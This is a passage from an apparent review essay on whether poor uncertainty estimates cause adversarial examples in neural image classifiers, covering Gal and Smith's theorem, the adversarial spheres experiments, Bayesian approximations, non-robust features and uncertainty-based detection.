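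*Uncertainty calibrated network initialization via pretraining with random noise* (2025), a conference abstract on the same method, explains the reasoning behind it. A network with random starting weights has learned nothing about its task, so its confidence should equal chance, for example 10% with ten classes. The researchers found that untrained networks were far more confident than this, and they argue that the initial mismatch keeps confidence from matching accuracy as the network learns. Training on noise first brought confidence close to chance, and the networks had significantly lower calibration error after learning from data. If the noise came with random labels, training with cross-entropy would by itself bring confidence close to chance, because predicting equal probabilities for all classes then gives the lowest average loss.

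Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* reports that the warmed-up networks also gave lower confidence on kinds of data they had not learned, where conventional networks tended to be confidently wrong. NDTV's *AI Model Finally Learns To Say I'm Not Sure* is more cautious about random initialisation, saying that it may be a fundamental cause of overconfidence.

The caution seems right. In the experiments of Morosini and colleagues, calibration error was small at the start of training and rose only afterwards, so high initial confidence is not universal and probably depends on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights. A warm-up also doesn't remove the later causes of overconfidence. During real training, widening the logit gap on a correctly classified example still lowers the loss, and a warmed-up ReLU network that satisfies the condition of the theorem still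 becomes certain far from its data. Hein and colleagues kept noise in the training set throughout, rather than only for a short warm-up, and still found near-certain predictions right next to the noise images until they trained against those specifically. A brief exposure to noise seems unlikely to give more protection against inputs that someone has deliberately searched for.

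## Would a network with perfect uncertainty have adversarial examples?

The strong form of the claim is hard to test on real networks, because a defender can blame any successful attack on a crude approximation of the uncertainty. Gal and Smith avoid this problem by asking what would follow if the uncertainty were perfect. They prove that a network cannot have adversarial examples if it meets two conditions, one on its invariances and one on its uncertainty. The proof is only a few lines long, and the result depends mostly on the conditions.

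### The theorem

Gal and Smith define adversarial examples narrowly, counting only confident errors. Their definition also covers any input far from the training data that the network classifies confidently, so it includes the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

Suppose the network tells cats from dogs and outputs a single number p, the probability of "cat", which changes continuously with the input. It confidently answers "cat" when p is above 1 − ε and "dog" when p is below ε. In this theorem, ε sets the confidence threshold, not the perturbation budget. Gal and Smith suggest ε = 0.1, so a confident answer has a probability above 90%.

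The invariance condition concerns transformations that leave the label probabilities unchanged, such as moving the cat a few pixels to the left. Adding every version of every training picture that these transformations can produce would give an enlarged, possibly infinite, training set. The network must output exactly 1 for every cat in this set and exactly 0 for every dog, so no picture can carry both labels. Nobody trains on the enlarged set. Instead, the architecture is supposed to treat all versions of a picture alike, so that a network that fits one version fits them all. The theorem's Bayesian network averages the predictions of many such networks.

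Because p is continuous and equals 1 at a training picture of a cat, it stays above 1 − ε for all inputs in some ball around that picture. Every picture in the enlarged set has such a ball, with its own radius.

The uncertainty condition applies everywhere outside these balls. There, the mutual information must be higher than

H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

which is the entropy of a prediction that gives ε to one class and the rest to the other. For ε = 0.1 this is about 0.325 nats (with natural logarithms) or 0.469 bits. The averaged networks reach exactly this level of disagreement if nine in ten are certain of "cat" and one in ten is certain of "dog".

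The network makes no confident error on an altered picture, whether the picture lands inside one of the balls or outside all of them. If it lands inside the ball around a training picture of a cat, p is above 1 − ε and the network confidently predicts "cat", the label of the picture at the centre. If it lands outside every ball, the mutual information is above H(ε), and so is the predictive entropy, because mutual information can never exceed it. The entropy of a two-class prediction peaks at 50% and falls symmetrically on both sides, so p must lie between ε and 1 − ε, and the network is not confident of either class.

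Gal and Smith note that the argument extends to more than two classes and doesn't depend on Bayesian methods. It would also apply to a radial basis function network whose predictions became uniform quickly enough away from the data.

### How much the conditions assume

Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove such a network exists. Grosse and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, *Idealised Bayesian neural networks cannot have adversarial examples*. The later title, which refers to sufficient conditions, fits the result better.

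No continuous network can meet the uncertainty condition as stated. At a point on the outer edge of a ball around a cat, where no other ball covers it, p is at least 90% by continuity, because it is above 90% just inside the edge. The entropy there is therefore at most H(0.1). But the edge is not part of the ball, so the condition requires mutual information above H(0.1), which is impossible because mutual information cannot exceed entropy. The condition can instead require only that p lie between 10% and 90% outside the balls, which is all the proof uses from it.

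The repaired condition is also less strict in a useful way. Complete ignorance about the probability of "cat" gives a mutual information of only 0.28 bits, which would fail the original condition even though the averaged prediction is 50% and so is not overconfident.

After the repair, the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. The uncertainty condition rules out confident answers outside the balls, and the way the balls are constructed ensures that answers inside them match the training label. The result is still useful because it separates two requirements: a network has to identify which inputs are equivalent to its training data, and its confidence has to fall quickly enough everywhere else. Gal and Smith acknowledge that confidence does not fall quickly enough in every architecture, but say that uncertainty does increase far from the data in many practical Bayesian networks.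 An increase alone may not be enough. Kristiadi and colleagues, for instance, proved a bound for Bayesian ReLU networks that keeps confidence far from the data below 100%, but not necessarily below 90%.

The size of the balls matters, but the lemma guarantees only that each radius is above zero. If a ball is smaller than the attacker's perturbation budget, an invisible change can move a photograph out of it, and the network answers "don't know". Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, set a stricter standard, which requires a classifier to be right at every point within the attacker's budget of the data. They model the data as a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. A classifier can be right everywhere on this surface and wrong close to it, because so many directions lead off it. They also prove that,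 with realistic amounts of data, being right in balls around the training examples does not ensure being right everywhere within the attacker's budget of the surface. In the gaps between balls, Gal and Smith's network would avoid confident errors only by declining to answer.

Balls can also be too large or too close together. The proof assumes that the label at the centre is correct for the entire ball, but a cat's ball might contain a real dog unlike any in the training set. If the gap between a cat's ball and a dog's ball is smaller than the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, a small change can still move an input from one confident answer to the other. Continuity guarantees some gap between the two balls but no minimum width.

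Under Gal and Smith's definition, an attacker who only pushes a valid input into "don't know" has not succeeded. Whether this matters depends on what happens to unanswered inputs. If a spam filter delivers every message it is unsure about, a spammer only has to make it unsure. A lookup table that answers only for exact copies of its training pictures has no adversarial examples, but it has no practical use because it can't classify new pictures.

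Gal and Smith use the invariance condition to exclude such useless cases, because it ensures that the network also answers on new pictures. They concede that for real data it is very hard to say which transformations preserve the label, so they point to test accuracy instead, which was above 99% for their dropout network on handwritten digits. They argue that a classifier with no expected error on unambiguous data must have the right invariances almost everywhere. But testing on random examples can only show that errors are rare, so it can't rule out the rare errors an attacker looks for.

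### Errors on the concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed how many errors a network can make despite a nearly perfect test score. They invented a task with two classes of points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so a point's distance from the centre determines its class without ambiguity.

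"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack then moved points in small steps that increased the loss, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that it remained a valid input with the same label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. It found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

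A simpler network shows what had gone wrong. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, at least 325 of the coefficients fell outside this range. The network still classified almost all random points correctly, because the errors along different axes cancel when it adds them up. An attacker can cause a mistake by moving a point along a few of the bad axes. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary. But when they limited the data again and started training from a perfect boundary, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps, even as the average loss fell. Widening the logit gaps on typical points lowered the average loss but made the network do worse on the worst points.

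Gilmer and colleagues also proved that even rare errors must be close to most points. In n dimensions, a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The error region that stays furthest from the average point is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, and even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost that far. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy the formula gives a distance of 0.10. To double it, a classifier would have to reduce its errors from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

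The proof uses only the size of the error region, so the bound also holds for the region where a network answers "don't know". If a Bayesian network declines to answer on 1% of the inner sphere, a typical point lies within about 0.10 of an input where it declines. On this task, an attacker who only needs the network to decline will therefore almost always succeed, unless the network answers all but a tiny fraction of inputs. The bound does not carry over directly to images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of handwritten digit images, and the average distance from an image to that region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

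Errors on the spheres themselves seemed to contradict the idea that adversarial examples lie where data are rare. Gal and Smith reply that the network lacked the right invariance, which for this task is invariance to rotation. Rotating a point about the centre never changes its label, so a network built to ignore rotations needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others. Gal and Smith compare several idealised models on this task.

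| Idealised model | Confident errors on the spheres | Confident answers far from the spheres | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant network | None | Possible | Full |
| Bayesian network without the invariance | None | None | Low |
| Rotation-invariant Bayesian network | None | None | Full |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance limit | None | None | Low |

This reconciles the two results, but uncertainty matters less than the theorem suggests. On the spheres, the invariance removes every error even in an ordinary network. Without the invariance, uncertainty removes confident errors only by rejecting most valid inputs, and its distinct contribution is to handle points off the spheres. A rotation-invariant classifier's output depends only on a point's distance from the centre, which reduces the problem from 500 dimensions to one, but nobody has a comparably complete list of invariances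 for photographs of cats.

A method based on distances has a similar advantage. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that compares the distances between pairs of points, which don't change under rotation. The paper argues that this classifier makes almost no errors on the spheres with a modest amount of data. *Distance Learner* (2022) comes closer to the uncertainty condition by training a model to predict how far an input is from each class's data. On synthetic data, including 500-dimensional data, the model predicted distances accurately for inputs close to the data.

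A classifier can also be too invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a classifier that ignores some of the coordinates. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses, and enlarge the others until the point is back on the sphere. The classifier then wrongly assigns it to the inner sphere. Test accuracy would not reveal this flaw, since Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

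Knowing the true distribution of the data does not guarantee robustness either. Richardson and Weiss (2020) constructed image datasets for which they could compute the best possible classifier, and found it vulnerable when the distribution had certain asymmetries and robust when it was symmetric. More data could not improve this classifier, so it has no epistemic uncertainty. Shafahi et al. (2019), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain classes of problems. This does not necessarily contradict Gal and Smith, because their network can decline to answer.

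### Bayesian inference on the spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018) tested how well actual approximations work on this task in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*. Because the labels contain no noise, all the uncertainty is epistemic. They replaced the network with logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, which has one weight per coordinate, and trained it on only 1,000 points. The attacker could search an entire sphere for the worst point, however far it was from the starting point.

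The researchers compared a single best set of weights with several ways of averaging over many sets. The bootstrap trains each model on a different random resample of the data. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws weights in proportion to their posterior probability and was the most accurate method here. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. The last column below gives the wrong-class probability for a freshly drawn set of models on the points that had fooled the old set.

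| Method | Average confidence in the correct class | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same points, fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single set of weights | 100% | 99.9% | – |
| Bootstrap | 100% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| Laplace approximation | 50.1% | 49.9% | – |
| Variational inference | 99.1% | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| MCMC | 97.6% | 55.8% | 20.5% |
| MCMC, symmetric prior | 100% | 34.1% | 30.1% |

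With a threshold of 90%, MCMC has no adversarial examples in Gal and Smith's sense. At the worst point it still gives the wrong class a slightly higher probability, which counts as an error under the broader definition. The symmetric prior assumes before training that the weights are all close to some common value, which makes the boundary nearly a sphere. With this prior, the correct class had the higher probability even at the worst point the attack found, and average confidence returned to 100%. As the theorem predicts, uncertainty reduced the confidence of the errors, and the right symmetry removed them.

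In the other rows, a better approximation to the posterior did not reliably give better protection. The Laplace approximation resisted the attack only because it gave every input a probability of about 50%. The bootstrap models gave the same wrong answers as each other, and newly trained models made the same mistakes, so disagreement among separately trained models can miss errors that come from the training method. Variational inference did nearly as well as MCMC, although it ruled out the steep boundaries that are closest to the truth. A more flexible version fitted the posterior better but raised the worst wrong-class probability to 67.8%. These results weaken the argument that any failure must come from a crude approximation.

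Bekasov and Murray chose the symmetric prior because they already knew the answer was a sphere. They also caution that detecting adversarial examples does not fix them, since a good model should classify every valid input confidently and correctly.

### Gal and Smith's experiments

To test whether a real Bayesian network comes near the ideal, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a variational autoencoder on the MNIST digits. This kind of network compresses images into a few numbers and decodes them back into images. Theirs used two numbers per image, so each image corresponded to a point on a plane. They kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, put a small bell-shaped bump of probability on each image's point, and decoded 5,000 random points from the resulting distribution into new training images.

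When they attacked an ordinary LeNet on this dataset, the images became less probable on average as they became adversarial, even while still looking like the originals. They then trained a Bayesian LeNet with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). On a grid of points covering the plane, the network's mutual information was higher where images were less probable. Both findings fit the theorem, although some digits in the dataset are ambiguous, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

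Next they attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, which had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

| Network and perturbation budget | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy after attack | Average entropy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
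| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack did only a little better than noise against the HMC network, and Gal and Smith conclude that it failed. But the HMC network coped with noise considerably worse than the ordinary one, so the small difference between attack and noise is not entirely due to robustness against the attack. At the larger budget, the HMC network's entropy was also nearly the same for attacked and noisy images. The ordinary network became less certain under the weaker attack, then almost completely certain of its wrong answers under the stronger one. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Attacks lowered its entropy on most of 16 datasets, which is the opposite of what the uncertainty condition requires.

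The attack on the HMC network may also have been too weak. It drew a new set of weights for every gradient, so each step followed the slope of one sampled network. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker should target the averaged prediction, and they report that even networks trained with HMC were highly susceptible. They add that HMC is in practice limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

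Gal and Smith then compared HMC with Monte Carlo dropout on the real MNIST digits. The two measures of uncertainty were correlated, but dropout had "holes", regions far from the data where its mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. They used these holes in an attack that needs no gradients. It lays a grid over the plane of compressed images, computes the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the points furthest from the training data where uncertainty is still low. Of the resulting meaningless images, 76% received a probability above 90%, compared with 60% for a standard gradient attack, though the test used only 15 images.

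To fix this, they trained several dropout networks from different random weights and pooled their predictions. This filled some of the holes and worked better than pooling ordinary networks without dropout. At a budget of 0.1, the momentum attack changed the predictions of a set of four dropout networks on 26% of digits, compared with 37% for a single dropout network. At a budget of 0.175, it changed 79% and 91%, so pooling gave little protection against a stronger attack.

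In their last experiment, Gal and Smith used a larger convolutional network with dropout and tested whether mutual information could separate attacked photographs of cats and dogs from normal ones, at an attack budget of 0.2. The AUROC was 63% for one network and 77% for five pooled together, or 61% and 74% when counting only the attacks that had changed the answer. Gal and Smith name a gradient attack in their text but the stronger momentum method in their table of results, so it is unclear how hard the test was. Neither attack was designed to keep mutual information low, as an adaptive attacker's would be, yet the pooled networks still ranked about a quarter of the pairs of attacked and normal photographs in the wrong order.

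## Is missing uncertainty the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

Gal and Smith's theorem gives conditions under which a network would make no confident errors on altered pictures. But even if better uncertainty estimates could protect a network, real networks might be vulnerable for another reason. Researchers have proposed several causes, including a nearly linear response to the input, reliance on patterns people cannot see, small gaps between the top logits, and memorised wrong labels. Some of these would also make a network overconfident, so they do not all compete with missing uncertainty as an explanation.

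### Calibration without robustness

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling removed much of the calibration error of image classifiers without changing any of their answers. Every attack that worked before scaling therefore still works, so good average calibration on ordinary data is not enough to make a classifier robust.

Good calibration isn't necessary for robustness either. Multiplying a robust network's logits by ten would make it badly overconfident, but it would be exactly as hard to fool as before.

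Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's predictions, so the scaled network is less certain. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Any other linear correction can move the boundary between classes, which might affect robustness. But engineers fit these corrections to ordinary examples, and this procedure doesn't favour a boundary that is harder to cross.

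The argument is weaker under Gal and Smith's narrow definition, which counts only confident errors. A temperature of 2 turns 94% confidence in a wrong class into 80%, below their suggested threshold of 90%. The argument also doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty, which can be high for one input and low for another with the same logits.

### Many small changes to one score

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a classifier that adds up its inputs. Take a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results, and the sigmoid of this score is the probability of "cat". Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 moves every one in the direction that lowers the score, which falls by

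8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8

Changing each value in a photograph by 8/255 in the worst direction moves its score from +2 (88% confidence in "cat") to −2.8 (94% confidence in "dog"). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.09 if the weights all have the same absolute size. A change of about 3.3/255 per value in the worst direction is enough to bring the score to zero.

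Disagreement within an ensemble reveals the attack only if the models have learned different things. Suppose every model in the example gives "cat" 88% on the original photograph and the models' weights have the same signs, but the weights' average size is 0.045 in half the models and 0.055 in the other half. After the attack, the first half give "dog" 91% and the second half 96%, so their mutual information is only about 0.01 bits. If the ensemble were instead the attacked model and one with unrelated weights, the second model would still give "cat" about 88%, and the mutual information would be 0.58 bits.

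Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often learn similar things. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, and tested them on a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. In another test, they averaged twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one. The attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, although people can still read such digits.

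A shallow radial basis function network, by contrast, had little confidence in its errors. The attack gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on normal digits. A network that is less confident on inputs far from its training data can therefore still make many errors, but with low confidence. Such networks also generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions to fit the data well.

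The 2019 paper *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* disputes the linear explanation. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that moving in the direction of the attack crosses more regions than moving in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because a score can fall fairly steadily even as the input crosses many regions, and the sum in the example needs only a steady fall. Cubuk and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted very well how the logits respond to small perturbations, though less well for larger ones.

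The linear explanation is compatible with the claim that networks are overconfident. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves write that linear responses are overly confident at points that do not occur in the data. The same slopes that move the score from +2 to −2.8 make a network nearly certain far from its training data, so linearity could cause both overconfidence and vulnerability to adversarial examples.

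### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

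A feature is robustly useful if its average correlation with the label stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but small changes to the input can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

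High confidence in such features can be justified on ordinary photographs. Suppose half of all photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a network uses three independent cues. The animal's shape indicates the correct animal 80% of the time, and two textures too faint for people to notice each do so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a cat-like shape multiplies the odds of "cat" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each cat-like texture multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. When all three cues indicate a cat, the odds are 1,444 to 1, so the correct confidence is 99.9%.

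Now an attacker reverses both textures and leaves the shape alone. The picture still shows a cat, but the odds become 361 to 4 in favour of "dog", or 98.9% confidence. This confidence is also correct for ordinary photographs, because 98.9% of those with a cat-like shape reading and two dog-like textures do show dogs. This combination appears in 9% of all photographs, so the network would have seen many examples in training, and there is no reason for either its aleatoric or its epistemic uncertainty to be high.

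If the shape cue were more reliable, say right 99% of the time, the attack would still produce 78% confidence in "dog", but the same conflict between cues would occur in only about one ordinary photograph in 170. A measure of how unusual the input is might then flag the attacked image.

To show that non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like mislabeled ordinary photographs. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

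| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. In the last row, every training photograph of a given class has the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would be wrong on nearly every test photograph. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come largely from patterns that the attack added. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that these patterns help predict labels on natural data and are not just the result of overfitting to one training set.

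In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features. They started from unrelated photographs and changed each one until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a chosen training photograph. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly accurate and much more robust on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

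This result counts against the strong form of the claim, because the robust network had a single set of weights and no special representation of uncertainty. A network can therefore lack such a representation and still be robust on at least one dataset. However, the images were made with the help of an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how to get robustness without adversarial training.

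Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. The vulnerability of the best-fitting classifier depends only on the true distributions, so it would remain even with unlimited data, which would leave no epistemic uncertainty. This agrees with Richardson and Weiss, who found some optimal image classifiers vulnerable. In the normal-distribution model, robust training makes the classifier treat the non-robust features as noisier than they are, so it is less confident in them than ordinary data would justify.

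### Objections and later tests

Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the attack might also add faint traces of robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such traces in the version with random target classes. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the version with fixed wrong classes controls for this, because its robust features point to the wrong label. Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying the old network's features would help on new photographs only if those features predicted the labels.

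*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's attack searches for a change that makes one network choose the wrong class while ten separately trained networks still choose the right one. He then repeated the experiment with relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the network it targets | Fools a newly trained network | Test accuracy after training on relabelled images |
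|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Engstrom and colleagues accepted this result and said they had never meant to deny that such "bugs" exist. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not solve the problem as long as networks also rely on useful non-robust features.

The distinction affects whether disagreement within an ensemble can reveal adversarial examples. It should reveal Nakkiran's, which fool one network and leave almost all others unaffected. A standard attack leads a new network to the same wrong class about half the time, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to networks learning similar features from the same data. Among the five architectures they tested, the original adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled images. An attacker who knows that the defender checks for disagreement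 can choose changes that fool many networks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning. They found that these features help little in methods that learn without labels, such as diffusion models and masked image modelling, and described them as shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This weakens the idea that non-robust features describe the world as well as robust ones do, but it has little effect on the explanation of confident errors, because a shortcut that predicts labels on ordinary photographs still justifies high confidence on those photographs.

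### Small gaps between logits

Cubuk and colleagues found that, for small perturbation budgets, networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the budget, whatever the architecture or dataset. This held even for a network trained on digits with shuffled labels. At a budget of 0.2 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, all the ImageNet networks they studied lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy.

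Their explanation is that the smallest successful change is approximately

(top logit − second logit) / (rate at which the attack closes this gap)

In the linear example, the gap is 2 and the attack closes it at a rate of 0.05 × 3,072 = 153.6, so a perturbation of 0.013, or 3.3/255, is enough to close it. Cubuk and colleagues found that many inputs have almost no gap between the top two logits, and they call this abundance of small gaps an inherent uncertainty of the networks. If gaps close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, doubling a small budget doubles the number of inputs an attacker can push across the boundary.

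They therefore tried to make the networks more certain by adding a multiple of the prediction's entropy to the training loss, so that more confident predictions lowered the loss. This improved accuracy under white-box attacks, mainly single-step ones, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, both for ordinary networks and for those with adversarial training. It lowered accuracy on normal images by 0.8 points in one of the digit networks, but did not lower it in the CIFAR-10 network. It did not significantly improve accuracy under black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not use the defended network's gradients.

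Training for more confidence appeared to make the networks harder to fool, which is the opposite of what the overconfidence account would suggest. But the result with black-box attacks makes this weak evidence of real robustness. A very confident network has an almost flat loss, so its slope may give a white-box attacker poor guidance even when a successful change exists. A network can also satisfy the entropy penalty by enlarging all its logits. This multiplies the gap between logits and the rate at which that gap changes with the input by the same factor, so the smallest successful change stays the same.

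Uncertainty could still serve as a warning when the gaps are small. If an attack closes a gap of 0.1 and opens one of 0.1 on the other side, confidence in the wrong class is only 52%, and a network that declined to answer below 60% would avoid the error. A larger budget lets the attack push the input past this low-confidence range, as in the linear example.

### Memorised wrong labels

Neural networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and often lose little accuracy on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it can make almost every input vulnerable to adversarial examples.

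Suppose the data form 100 equally common clumps, each containing only one class, and each training label has a 1% chance of being wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, the theorem gives a probability of at least 95% that every clump contains a wrongly labelled example. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly gives the wrong answer at each of these examples. An attacker who can move any input by the width of its clump can then always reach one and cause an error. More data makes this worse because it adds wrong labels to memorise. The result applies to any type of classifier, but the clumps have to be small compared with the changes the attacker can make, and real photographs may not be packed that tightly.

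Nakkiran built an extreme case from all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. On a brightness scale from −1 to +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A residual network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

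Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 9,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits (15%). An ordinary network fitted all the random labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training digits, 994 of which had random labels. The researchers take this as evidence that robust training avoids memorising noise, though the robust network still fitted most of the random labels.

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but reports that the labelling mistakes people actually make do less harm than random ones. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a similar result for linear models with more weights than data points. Even when the true function is robust, the smallest weights that fit the noisy data exactly give a vulnerable model.

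Memorised noise cannot be the whole explanation. Sanyal and colleagues write that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make them robust. They also blame a preference for overly simple boundaries between classes. When they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its outputs into broader groups, it was harder to fool than a network trained directly on the broad groups.

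Of these explanations, memorised noise fits the uncertainty account best. In Nakkiran's example, the true probability of the usual label is 90% for every image. A network that represented this ambiguity correctly would give the usual label 90% everywhere, leave the 10% of wrong training labels unfitted, and keep the robust boundary.

### Which accounts compete?

The explanation based on non-robust features is the most serious rival to the strong form of the claim. If a network's confidence in a faint texture is correct for ordinary data, then representing uncertainty about that data better would not lower that confidence. A defender of the claim would have to add a requirement that doesn't come from the data, namely that changes too small for people to notice should not affect the answer. Cubuk and colleagues' explanation also competes with the strong form, because they recommend making networks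 more confident, but their evidence that this helps is weak.

Linearity and memorised labels may each cause both overconfidence and adversarial errors. An ensemble might help more with memorised labels, because networks that have memorised a wrong label in different ways may disagree near the mislabelled example. It would help less with linearity, since networks that share the same slopes will make the same mistakes.

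Several of these causes could operate in one network, and Ilyas and colleagues say that there may be causes other than the one they propose. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them separate.

The weak form of the claim is compatible with any of these causes, as long as altered inputs also score as unusual on the measure of uncertainty. Non-robust features are again the hardest cause to reconcile with the claim, because an altered photograph can contain the same combination of cues as many ordinary ones.

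## Does measured uncertainty rise on adversarial inputs?

Researchers can test the weak form of the claim by attacking a network and checking whether its uncertainty is higher on the altered inputs than on normal ones. The result depends on the uncertainty measure, the attack and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

### From a score to a detector

A detector based on uncertainty rejects every input whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. The defender computes the score on a set of normal inputs and picks a threshold that, say, 5% of them exceed, which makes the false alarm rate 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more normal inputs.

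The AUROC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, so a high value doesn't guarantee a useful detector at any particular threshold. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector catches 9 of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also rejects about 500 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of the rejected inputs are adversarial. An AUROC below 50% means the score is usually lower on adversarial inputs than on normal ones, which is the opposite of what the weak form predicts.

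An attack can fail by being detected or by leaving the network's answer unchanged, but a detection rate measures only the first. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure a joint success rate, the share of inputs on which an attack both changes the answer and escapes detection. They report it at the detection threshold where it equals the false alarm rate.

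### Early positive results

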